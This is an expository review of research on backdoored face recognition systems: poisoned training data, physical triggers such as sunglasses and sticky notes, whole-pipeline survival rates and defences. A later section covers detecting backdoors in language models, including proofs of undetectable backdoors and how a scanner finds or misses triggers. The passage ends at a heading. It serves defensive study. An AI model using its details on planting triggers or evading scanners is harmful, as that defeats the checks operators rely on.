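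The early results therefore left it unclear whether real products were at risk. Developers often train a feature extractor with a temporary final layer that has one output for each person in the training data, then remove that layer before using the extractor. This also removes any backdoor that depends on the layer. To work in a product, the trigger has to bring the embeddings of two strangers closer together than the matching threshold, while the extractor still keeps them apart when neither wears the trigger.

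### From a fixed list to new faces

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether the older attacks carry over to new faces. They planted backdoors in classifiers trained to recognize 5 to 100 people, then used the same networks to compare new faces. The attacks worked when the networks chose from a fixed list of people but did badly when they compared new faces.

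The networks also became poor at ordinary face recognition. In tests with sunglasses, a hat or a red square as the trigger, the researchers set a threshold at which 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people would produce a match. At that threshold, every network failed to match at least 56% of ordinary pairs of pictures of the same person. NIST recommends a failure rate below 5%, so no customer would accept such a system. The triggers also failed to link a face to the target at least 28% of the time.

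Voth and colleagues then designed an attack for open-set systems that changes the training goal, so that the extractor learns to behave normally on ordinary faces and maliciously on triggered ones at the same time. They report that this makes backdoors effective in such systems. The attacker must control the training itself, as a dishonest contractor or supplier would, because slipping pictures into a dataset is not enough.

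Altering the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned the data for feature extractors trained on 5.8 million pictures of about 86,000 people, without changing the training procedure. When two different people both carried the trigger, the best of these backdoors made them match up to 100% of the time. Most of the backdoored extractors were about as accurate on ordinary faces as clean ones.

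These results probably differ because the networks had different amounts of training. A network trained to separate only 100 people is a weak feature extractor with or without a backdoor. The closed-set attacks may have failed largely because they started from networks trained on so few people.

The share of poisoned training pictures also mattered. In a test on one extractor, a small patch worked as a trigger at least 99% of the time when 0.05% of the training pictures carried it, but at most 4.2% of the time when 0.01% did. In a dataset of 5.8 million pictures, these shares are about 2,900 and 580 pictures. Le Roux and colleagues think that an extractor forgets the trigger if it appears too rarely in training.

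Developers can therefore take a simple precaution by limiting the number of pictures per person. The attacker in that test put all the poisoned pictures under one identity, while the average person in the dataset has about 68 pictures. An identity with 2,900 would stand out, and a limit would remove most of the poisoned pictures. Le Roux and colleagues recommend such a limit, together with datasets that cover many people. They also propose a defence called Early Identity Pruning, which relies on extractors learning a poisoned identity unusually fast.

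### Testing whole systems

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 complete systems to find out how often a triggered face gets past every stage. They tried 15 attack scenarios, each with at most one compromised network. The attacker had either poisoned that network's training data or supplied the finished network.

The test set held 4,096 pictures of 256 people. Half the pictures showed live faces, and half were spoofs such as printed photos. Together they formed more than 250,000 pairs of pictures of different people. Le Roux and colleagues added the triggers digitally. Some were patches, such as a small square or a pair of glasses, and others were a wave pattern spread across the whole face. The wave pattern often had the highest success rates, but the researchers acknowledge that it would be hard to use in real life.

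They measured each attack by its survival rate, the product of the pass rates at the three networks. For the extractor's rate, both pictures in a pair carry the trigger but show different people, as in an all-to-one attack. The survival rate assumes the insider has already enrolled, so it leaves out the chance that the insider's own triggered picture fails at enrolment. An insider could probably try several times and would need to succeed only once.

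Two attacks on the same combination of networks show how much the middle stage matters.

| Compromised network | Trigger | Detected | Passed by antispoofer | Matched by extractor | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antispoofer | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

With the compromised antispoofer, the attack's overall success rate was 0.942 × 0.977 × 0.896, or about 0.825. With the compromised extractor, it was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 0.198. The extractor's backdoor worked on nearly every triggered face that reached it, but a clean antispoofer had already rejected about four in five. Testing this extractor in isolation would have overestimated the attack's success about fivefold.

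The high match rate in the first attack is surprising because the extractor had no backdoor. The wave pattern covers so much of the face that the extractor produces similar features for two strangers. A similar effect may explain the scarf-and-glasses result in the German tests of Windows Hello.

A small patch doesn't have this effect. When Le Roux and colleagues used one to attack the same antispoofer, 43.3% of the triggered faces got past it, but the clean extractor matched only 2.9% of those. The survival rate was 1.2%.

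That figure understates the danger of a compromised antispoofer because it covers only attackers who pose as an insider. An attacker with no insider could hold up a photo of an ordinary employee with the patch on it, and the extractor should correctly match the photo to that employee. For this attack, the more relevant comparison is that 43.3% of spoofs passed with the patch and 18.8% passed without it.

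An attacker may also get more than one try. If each attempt had an independent 19.8% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 67% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a trigger that fails in one light will probably fail again in the same light. Even so, an unreliable backdoor has more chances to work if the system allows unlimited attempts.

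### Two misleading columns

In the 2026 version of the study, the main table of survival rates also lists results for faces without a trigger. Two of these columns are labeled "false rejection rate", which cannot be right.

The column makes sense as the share of pictures that pass. If its label were correct, the clean antispoofer in the examples above would reject 96.0% of live faces, making the system unusable. When the antispoofer is clean, the pictures are live faces, so 96.0% is a good result. When it has the backdoor, the pictures are spoofs, so the 14.4% listed for the wave-pattern attack means that about one in seven ordinary spoofs passed without a trigger.

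The second column gives 3.7% for the extractor in the clean system. The 2025 version of the paper calls this measurement a false match rate, and one faulty extractor in the study supports that reading. It matched nearly every pair of faces, and its entry in the column is about 99%. Its false rejection rate would have been close to zero, since it rejected almost nobody.

The wrong labels don't affect the survival rates, which use neither column. But the second column, correctly labeled, shows a false match rate of 3.7%, meaning that about 1 in 27 pairs of strangers matched without a trigger. That is about 370 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that NIST's guidelines set for logins.

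A stricter threshold would make every match harder, including those caused by a trigger. The effect should be largest when the extractor is clean and the attack relies on the pattern to make strangers look alike. The results for different extractors, shown in the table below, fit this. All five systems use the same detector and the same compromised antispoofer, and all were tested with the wave pattern.

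| Extractor | Strangers matched without a trigger | Strangers matched with the trigger | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-SE-50 | 0.7% | 21.4% | 20.5% |
| ResNet50 | 1.4% | 62.5% | 59.8% |
| MobileFaceNet | 3.6% | 88.8% | 84.9% |
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.8% | 62.8% | 60.1% |
| RobFaceNet | 12.5% | 95.7% | 91.5% |

The extractor that wrongly matched different people least often was also the hardest to fool, and the one that did so most often was the easiest. GhostFaceNetV2 doesn't fit this pattern, and five extractors are too few to establish a rule. Still, the same attack would probably achieve less than the 82.5% in the first worked example if the system used a strict threshold.

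A backdoor in the extractor may be less sensitive to the threshold. In the same kind of test, IR-SE-50 with a patch backdoor matched at least 94.8% of triggered pairs but only about 0.8% of ordinary strangers. A tighter threshold would therefore help against some of these attacks but might not help against others.

### A compromised detector

Le Roux and colleagues found two ways to attack the detector, even though it only locates faces and doesn't identify them. In one, a face generation attack, the detector reports a face where there is only a trigger pattern, and the rest of the system processes the pattern as a face. If an insider has enrolled the pattern, anyone who carries a copy can match it.

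A landmark shift attack makes the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth, so alignment rotates the face to the wrong angle. The antispoofer and extractor were not trained on faces at that angle. The extractor often matches two strangers whose faces are misaligned in the same way.

Averaged over the systems tested, the best survival rates for each compromised network were as follows.

| Compromised network | Best patch | Wave pattern |
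|---|---|---|
| Detector | 19.4% | 74.8% |
| Antispoofer | 36.5% | 61.0% |
| Extractor | 21.7% | 64.1% |

The detector was the best target in 16 of the 20 systems when the trigger was the wave pattern. When the trigger was a patch in the form of a pair of glasses, the best target was the antispoofer. The extractor, which most earlier research attacked, was not the best target overall for either trigger. A company that buys its extractor from a trusted supplier but downloads a free detector has therefore protected only part of its system.

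Digital tests can overstate an attack's success even when the trigger is a patch. In one system, the face generation attack had a survival rate of 58.1% with a half-transparent patch, compared with 32.5% with a solid one. A printed pattern is solid, so the lower figure is the better guide to how the attack would work in front of a camera.

Replacing a single clean component could greatly change an attack's survival rate. With the wave pattern, a landmark shift attack had a survival rate of 93.4% in a system with an antispoofer called AENet. When the researchers replaced AENet with MobileNetV2 and kept the other two networks, the rate fell to 0.9%. The same replacement did not reduce the survival rate of the face generation attack, which went from 71.8% to 73.5%. Neither antispoofer was safer in general, so an operator would have to test the exact combination it uses.

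### Why the attacker needs an insider

The master face attack would need no insider, but Le Roux and colleagues could not make it work well. Its success rate on an extractor alone was at most 15.2% with the wave pattern and 9.4% with a patch, and less than 10% survived the whole system.

The best results also came from GhostFaceNetV2, the least accurate of the five extractors on its own. Some of the 15.2% may therefore be false matches that would have happened without a backdoor. An earlier study by Guo, Tondi and Barni demonstrated a master key backdoor, but on a different type of face comparison network. The failure here is good evidence that the methods the researchers tried don't work, but weaker evidence that future methods will fail too. Le Roux and colleagues call for more research on the question.

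Their working impersonation attacks were all of the all-to-one kind, so they depended on an insider. This seriously limits what an outside attacker can do. A supplier could plant the same backdoor in thousands of systems but could get into each one only after an accomplice had enrolled there.

The insider also takes a risk, since every entry by an accomplice is recorded under the insider's name. If a guard or colleague notices a stranger, the operator knows whose enrolment record to examine, and deleting it stops the attack until someone else enrols with the trigger. In return, the insider can let in any number of people without lending out a badge or being there. At a bank, the insider would be giving strangers access to the insider's own account, which might appeal to someone who sells accounts to criminals.

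Remote enrolment weakens this protection. In an office, a supervisor can ask a new employee to take off an odd pair of glasses. A bank that enrols customers through their phones has no staff present to do this, and it may accept almost anyone as a customer.

### The antispoofers were simple

All these survival rates depend on the antispoofer, which Le Roux and colleagues name as one of their study's main limitations. They used two standard networks that classify pictures as "live" or "spoof", while commercial suppliers have private data and more advanced methods that the researchers could not obtain.

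A better antispoofer could raise some of the survival rates. In the attacks on the extractor, the triggered pictures showed live people, but the antispoofer wrongly rejected most of them, perhaps because the digitally pasted square resembled a sign of a fake. One that recognised live people better might accept someone with a real sticker on their face, whose picture would then reach the backdoored extractor. A small test by the same researchers with a real sticky note partly supports this concern.

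A better antispoofer should protect more against printed photos and screens, if it has no backdoor itself. This is another reason not to treat 19.8% or 82.5% as an estimate for any commercial product. The figures show which parts of a system can fail and how the failures combine.

Le Roux and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with an extra network that rejects poor-quality pictures before they reach the antispoofer. The survival rate of the patch attack on the extractor was 51.3%, up from 19.8% without the extra network. An additional filter can only remove faces, so it could not have caused this rise if everything else had stayed the same. The two tests probably used different pictures or settings. In the preliminary test, 90.3% of the patched faces passed the quality check, which shows that most triggered faces can pass one, but the results are not evidence of how much such a check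 helps.

The faulty extractor was a GhostFaceNetV2 network with a master face backdoor. Its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was normal, but in a complete system it matched about 99% of all face pairs. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the alignment step added grey borders to the pictures and that these triggered the backdoor every time.

The same extractor had already failed on a separate test set, where it rejected 99% of genuine pairs with the threshold set to accept 1 impostor in 1,000. This was a warning, but a buyer who relied on the seven benchmarks would still have installed the extractor. A short trial of the complete system with a few dozen employees would have exposed the problem on the first day, but not a backdoor that worked as intended.

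### Other routes to a false match

Researchers have also studied four attacks that need different access. Two of them leave every network untouched.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned antispoofing data | Control of a large share of the training pictures | The antispoofer accepts a chosen spoof as live |
| Adversarial enrolment | An insider and a specially computed pattern | Others who wear the pattern match the insider |
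| Gradual poisoning of a stored face | Repeated access to a system that updates its records | The attacker matches the victim's record |
| Direct changes to the weights | The ability to edit the extractor's file | Errors only for people the attacker has chosen |

In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) hid features of a spoof picture inside pictures of live faces. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, so a person checking the dataset would have little reason to remove them. A spoof detector trained on them could learn to accept that spoof while still rejecting others.

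In the best result, the antispoofer accepted the chosen spoof every time, and its average error on ordinary pictures fell slightly, from 2.56% to 1.98%. A second antispoofer also accepted its chosen spoof every time, but its error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%. Iwamatsu and colleagues describe this as almost no change, but a customer who compared the two versions would probably notice that errors had risen by half. On another dataset, the highest success rate they list is 43%.

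The attack required poisoning a large share of the data. The two perfect results used 50% and 60% poisoned data, and the 43% result used 80%. In the 2023 survey of practitioners, few took even a tenth of their training data from public sources. The attack seems to be the realistic threat that Iwamatsu and colleagues call it only if the attacker supplies most of the dataset or trains the antispoofer, and such an attacker would have simpler ways to plant a backdoor.

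However, the attack might not need an insider. The trigger was a picture of one particular person on a screen. If that person had enrolled normally, a clean extractor should match the picture to their record once the antispoofer let it through. Iwamatsu and colleagues tested only the antispoofer, so they did not measure how often the whole attack would succeed.

In adversarial enrolment, an insider enrols wearing a specially computed mask pattern, without tampering with any network. Chen and colleagues described a version of this attack in 2024, and Le Roux and colleagues included it among their 15 scenarios.

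The attacker did not need a copy of the target's extractor either. Le Roux and colleagues computed the pattern on other extractors, and 95.9% of the pairs that reached the target extractor still matched. The average survival rate was 24.3%, slightly higher than the 21.7% for the best patch backdoor in an extractor. In these tests, compromising the extractor did not make the attack more reliable.

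A backdoor might still be worth the effort because its trigger can be smaller and more ordinary than a computed mask, which covers part of the face and looks strange. But where nobody watches the camera, an insider could get much the same result by using such a mask on a system without a backdoor.

Lovisotto and colleagues studied systems that update a stored face after successful logins. The attacker presents a series of altered faces, each a little closer to the attacker's own, and the system adds them to the victim's record. Eventually the system accepts the attacker as well as the victim. The attack is easier for someone who knows which feature extractor the system uses.

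The researchers call the result a biometric backdoor, but it differs from a backdoor in a model because no network has learned a trigger. The attack changes one person's record, so deleting that record and enrolling the person again would remove the backdoor. An operator could also make the attack harder by updating a stored face only after the user proves their identity in another way, for instance with a physical security key.

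Zehavi and Shamir (2023) showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a small part of a face model's weights, with no further training. One version of the attack makes the model treat pictures of a chosen person as pictures of different people, so the person escapes recognition. Another makes it treat two chosen people as the same person. Their faces act as the trigger, so neither has to wear anything special.

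The second version could let an attacker log in as a particular victim without an insider's help. In this respect it resembles the one-to-one attacks by Unnervik and colleagues (reviewed by Le Roux and colleagues), which train an extractor on pictures of both the attacker and the victim. In both cases the attacker has to choose the people in advance, so the backdoor cannot be sold to strangers or spread through a popular model in the hope that someone will use it.

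This backdoor is also very hard to find by testing. A search for suspicious stickers or glasses would find nothing, and a benchmark would reveal the error only if it included the chosen people. An operator who has a trusted copy of the extractor can at least compare its hash with that of the deployed file.

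## Tests with real objects worn or held by people

In the digital experiments, researchers pasted the trigger into a finished picture, so they controlled its shape and colour. Someone who wears a trigger in front of a camera has much less control. Lighting changes the object's colour, and turning the head changes its outline. The object covers fewer pixels from further away, and hair or a hand may hide part of it. Sunglasses can also hide the eyes, which the system needs to align the face.

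These changes matter because a network may have learned only one version of the trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that common attacks become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs from that in the training pictures. In tests with real people, success rates have ranged from about 20% to nearly 100%, depending on the object, the system and whether the attempts took place on the same day.

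### Two pairs of glasses

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the earliest tests. The researchers photographed five friends wearing black sunglasses and then red-framed reading glasses, from five angles in each pair, for a total of 50 unedited photos. The target was a classifier with a fixed list of 1,283 people, and the attacker only had to add mislabelled pictures to its training data.

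To test each friend, the researchers trained the network on photos of the other four, along with edited pictures, so it had never seen that friend's face. With 40 poisoned pictures in the training data, the sunglasses worked in every photo of two of the friends. For the other three, they failed in at least one photo even with 200 poisoned pictures. The reading glasses did worse, probably because they cover less of the face.

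The reading glasses worked at least 20% of the time for every friend once there were 80 poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues call this a severe threat because the glasses worked from at least one angle for each friend. But each friend's rate comes from five photos, so 20% is one photo. An attacker could try several angles, though a system that makes people look straight at the camera would leave few to try.

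The results also varied by network. On a second network, the reading glasses triggered the backdoor in every photo of one friend after 20 poisoned pictures, while 200 had not been enough on the first.

### Seven objects and ten volunteers

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2021) describes a much larger test. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. In 2,670 of the photos, the volunteer wore one of seven objects. The researchers then trained three types of network to tell the ten people apart. In the main test, a quarter of the training photos showed the trigger object and were labelled with the target's name.

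| Object | Attack success rate, range over three networks | Accuracy on ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 94–100% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 96–100% | 90–98% |
| Temporary face tattoos (two designs) | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 94–98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 58–85% | 63–92% |

Clean networks recognised 99–100% of ordinary photos. Wenger and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' loss of accuracy as negligible. That is true for the sunglasses, but some networks backdoored with the dots or tattoos got one ordinary photo in ten wrong. A company's staff would soon report errors that frequent.

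The earrings failed because of where people wear them. They were about the same size as the tattoos, which worked well. When the researchers digitally moved an earring to the middle of the face, its success rate in one network rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses to the neck cut their success rate from 99% to 81%. Face networks rely mostly on features near the centre of the face, so they have trouble learning a trigger at the edge. In a deployed system, face alignment might also crop the earring out.

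The earrings' best result, 85%, came from the network that recognised only 63% of ordinary photos. Networks with an earring backdoor often misclassified ordinary faces as the target, so some of that 85% was probably due to this error rather than to the earrings.

The larger objects, the sunglasses and bandana, still triggered the backdoor when the researchers blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photos, even when the network had begun to misidentify ordinary faces. In a small video test at a new location, the bandana triggered it about 95% of the time.

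However, the same ten volunteers appeared in both the training and the test photos. A network is more easily fooled by someone in a bandana if its training data included photos of that person in a bandana, labelled with the target's name. An accomplice at a real entrance would usually not have been in the training photos, so the weaker results from Chen and colleagues may be a better guide.

Wenger and colleagues also tested the case where an attacker supplies only part of the dataset. They added the volunteers' photos to those of 65 public figures and tried to make the volunteers pass as one of the public figures. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, while the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. Real sunglasses and bandanas also set off backdoors that the networks had learned from edited pictures, so an attacker might not need to photograph anyone.

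### Four defences against worn triggers

The same study tested four defences against the six objects that worked as triggers. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change that, when added to any input, makes a trained model give the same answer. It flagged 60% of the models with a dot-sticker backdoor, 30% of those with tape and 10% of those with sunglasses, but none with a bandana or tattoo.

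Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for training photos that cause unusual activity inside the network. On average, they found between 41% and 54% of the poisoned photos, depending on the object. Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged more than half of the clean ones. Deleting the photos that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the network reduced the attack success rate by less than 2%.

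At login, STRIP blends the new photo with other pictures and flags it if the network's prediction stays the same. It detected between 11% and 41% of the triggered photos.

All four defences rely on the trigger looking unlike anything in the ordinary data. That is a fair assumption for a square of random pixels, but real accessories resemble things already in photos of faces, and the researchers found that the network reacted similarly to the accessories and to those things.

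A simpler check could have exposed this attack. The poisoned photos showed several different people under one person's name, so anyone who looked through that person's photos would have seen the wrong faces. Looking through the photos is easy with ten people but takes a lot of work with millions of photos.

### When innocent people set off the backdoor

An ordinary object makes a convenient trigger, but other people may set off the backdoor by wearing something similar. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often.

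The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories set it off 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This selectivity depended on three volunteers who wore glasses in their ordinary photos. When the researchers trained new networks without those three, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

In an office, an employee with a new headband might fail to match their own record. Operators can check for this before they install a system by testing it with ordinary hats, scarves and glasses. An attacker can train the model to be more selective, but when the researchers did this for the bandana, some false activations remained. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) proposes a way to work out the trigger from a suspect model, which could save operators from guessing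 which objects to try.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, collected 8,104 photos just to measure the problem. Their face dataset has 21,238 photos of ten volunteers and seven accessories. They argue that an all-to-one attack with a physical trigger has little practical use, because innocent people would set it off and report it. The argument is good for hats and sunglasses but weaker for objects that people don't normally hold up to a camera.

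Dao and colleagues instead studied an attack in which one specific person passes as another. They made faint changes to photos of the target but left the names correct, so checking for mislabeled photos would not reveal the attack. With sunglasses as the trigger, the strongest version worked 85–100% of the time across five pairs of people. With fainter changes, the same method never worked for one of the pairs, so an attacker has to balance reliability against the risk of being noticed.

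For another pair of people, the sunglasses made the network confuse the two in 26% of photos before the researchers had poisoned anything. They suspect this happened because the target wore glasses of a similar shape.

### Make-up that nobody wore

Make-up would be a more discreet trigger than a bandana. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) report average success rates of 96.0% and 99.8% on two sets of celebrity photos. But they added the make-up with software in both training and testing, and never tried the attack with real cosmetics in front of a camera.

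Real make-up might not reproduce the effect. The researchers adjusted their software to the network under attack, which made the make-up less visible and the edited photos closer to the originals. The network may therefore have learned details that a person could not paint on. *MakeupAttack* is good evidence that a network can learn a make-up style as a trigger, but it belongs with the digital experiments.

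### A sticky note in front of a complete system

All the tests so far used classifiers with a fixed list of people and no antispoofer. Le Roux and colleagues tested a complete system that compares embeddings, with a beige sticky note as the trigger. They put the backdoor in the feature extractor by poisoning its training data with pictures of the note, and it worked every time in digital tests.

They then photographed ten people holding the note, nine times over two days, which gave at least 50 pairs of pictures per day. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs taken on the same day, but only about 20% for pairs taken on different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

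The lower figure matters more for an all-to-one attack, because the insider would normally enrol days or weeks before an accomplice tries to get in. That rate is still serious for a security system, although the study doesn't report how often these ten people matched one another without the note. An attacker might succeed more often by reproducing the enrolment lighting, which would be easier at an indoor door terminal than on a phone.

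The same-day result is much higher than the 19.8% survival rate of a digital patch on the same combination of networks. This fits the idea that the antispoofer treated the pasted patch as a sign of a fake and was less likely to do so with a real note. But the two tests used different triggers and pictures, and the researchers give only an overall rate for the note, so it isn't clear which stage caused the difference.

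The attack failed when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, when someone drew a large circle on it or crossed it out, and when squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. The extractor seems to have needed clean edges and a large beige area.

Le Roux and colleagues also tested a backdoored detector with two triggers printed on white paper. One made the detector report a face where there was only a pattern. When the insider and the attacker used the same pattern, the survival rate was above 95%, though they don't report how many people or attempts this covers. This may have worked so well because two pictures of one printed pattern differ less than two people's faces do.

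This attack should be obvious to anyone who looks at the saved picture, because the "face" is a sheet of paper. Rejecting pictures with more than one detected face might also help, unless the attacker stays out of view.

The other printed trigger was meant to make the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth. The detector kept switching between the right and wrong positions, and the researchers did not calculate a survival rate. This trigger might let an attacker into a system that accepts a person after one good frame, but might not work on a system that needs several consistent frames.

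### From ten volunteers to a real entrance

None of these tests used a commercial face check. Some products have infrared or depth cameras, which may not register a coloured sticker the way an ordinary camera does. Commercial antispoofers are also likely to be better than the one Le Roux and colleagues used.

Ten people are too few to show how widely a trigger works. Even if an object worked on all ten people in a random sample, it could still fail on about a quarter of the population. The volunteers were not a random sample, and all ten in the study by Dao and colleagues were Asian. Taking more photos of the same people or pairing them in more ways doesn't solve this problem. If the 50 same-day pairs in the sticky-note test were independent, the margin of error for the 70% result would be about 13 percentage points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from only ten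 people.

The participants also held or wore the object as the researchers wanted, and no guard asked them to take it off. An attacker would have to wear or hold it under observation, but could practise beforehand and choose a quiet moment. A more convincing test would use a product that companies have deployed, enrol people on one day, and bring in strangers weeks later to try it with and without the object.

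### Objects already in public datasets

Larger tests are rare partly because collecting the photos takes so long. It took months to collect the 3,205 photos of ten volunteers. To avoid this delay, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections of photos of everyday things, for objects that often appear alongside many others. Jeans, for example, appear in photos of skateboards, guitars and motorcycles.

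Such an object can serve as a trigger without anyone editing it into a picture, but an attacker still has to change the labels. If photos of skateboards with jeans are mislabelled, a network can learn to give the wrong answer whenever jeans are present. The researchers report that these backdoors behaved like those from specially collected photos and resisted most defences. They tested object recognition, so the results don't show that an attacker could do the same with a face dataset. Still, a developer who checks only for edited pictures could miss an attack that changes only labels.

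Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found similar weaknesses without any relabelling. They identified 315 in 56 ordinary models from the internet, while existing backdoor scanners found at most 65. They call these natural backdoors and consider them as dangerous as planted ones. However, an attacker can only use errors the model already makes, as with adversarial examples.

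Sunglasses made the face recognition model misidentify two of Dao and colleagues' volunteers even before it was poisoned. The scarf and glasses in the German tests of Windows Hello may also have caused errors without a backdoor.

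## Whether a hidden trigger can be found before deployment

A company deciding whether to deploy a model usually doesn't know what a trigger might look like. It can run ordinary tests, search the model for signs of a backdoor, compare its weights with a trusted copy, or retrain it to try to remove any backdoor. Each method works against some backdoors, but none can show that an arbitrary model is free of them.

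### What a million tests can show

Suppose a company runs n tests on a toxicity filter and the filter passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. After a million tests without a failure, the limit is about 3 in a million.

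This limit applies only to inputs like the ones in the tests. Let q be the share of these inputs that contain the trigger and s the attack success rate when the trigger is present. The backdoor causes failures at a rate of q × s, and the tests limit only this product. If none of these inputs contain the trigger, q is zero and s could still be 100%. An attacker can type the trigger deliberately, and the attack then succeeds at rate s however rare the trigger is in the tests.

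Large tests are more useful against triggers that ordinary people use. If a phrase occurs in one message in 10,000, a million real messages should contain about 100 examples of it. If it occurs in one message in a million, the chance of including at least one example is about 63%. Even when a test includes the trigger, someone has to notice the bad behaviour.

A tester is very unlikely to guess an unusual trigger if the guess has to be exact. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so a million different guesses would have a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. But real backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying every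 token in the vocabulary, provided they could recognise the backdoor's effect.

### A proof that some backdoors escape every test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that testing won't find, if secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and gives the attacker's answer if it is. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the backdoor. The trigger is also different for every input, so capturing one triggered input doesn't help anyone make another.

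This proof covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second proof for a simpler type of model, in which the trainer picks some of the weights at random and trains only the rest. The trainer can rig the random choice so that nobody can detect the rigging in a realistic time, even with all the weights and the training data. The second proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to lattice-based encryption is hard to solve.

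The second proof doesn't extend to large language models or to the deep networks used in face authentication, and neither proof shows that anyone has used such a backdoor. But unless the cryptography fails, the proofs rule out a general test that could certify any model as clean from its answers alone.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) responds to the earlier result by showing that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. The simplest case is a model that predicts a linear function f, where f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Since x may contain a trigger, the defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Both queries look random, so they are unlikely to contain the trigger. The defender can repeat this with other values of r to correct occasional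 mistakes.

The method works because the defender knows what kind of function the right answers follow. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a comment is abusive or whose face is in a picture. The reply therefore shows that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed, but it doesn't give a company a way to remove one from its chatbot.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

A backdoor planted by poisoning training data has no cryptographic protection and often leaves traces. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 looks for these traces in a language model's weights. It works in four steps.

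1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. This leaves a short list of strings that may contain the trigger.
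3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how far the model's behaviour changes.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor and gives the candidate as the likely trigger.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

L = γ·L(attention) + δ·L(entropy) + ζ·L(divergence)

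A low score is suspicious, and the Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. Attention determines how much each token in the input affects the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens interact mainly with one another and have little effect on how the rest of the prompt is processed. Entropy measures the randomness of the output. It is 2 bits when four next words are equally likely and zero when only one is possible, so it falls sharply if the trigger always produces the same sentence. Divergence measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

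The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, of which they had made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Model family | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 of 3 |
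| Fixed sentence | Downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. For three of the five fixed-sentence backdoors it missed, it picked out part of the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger. For the other two, the trigger was missing from the short list. Two earlier scanners did worse on the fixed-sentence models.

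The fixed-sentence check raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same reasoning as for the million tests, this is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 21%. A harmless phrase about becoming a doctor brought one clean Llama 2 model close to the threshold. These results don't show how often the insecure-code check would raise a false alarm.

False alarms would matter a great deal on a platform with millions of models. Suppose one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, and the scanner found 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models. Among a million models, it would find 88 backdoors and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only the 88% comes from the study. A company that checks one model is in a better position because it can try the suggested trigger and see what the model does.

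### Backdoors the scanner may miss

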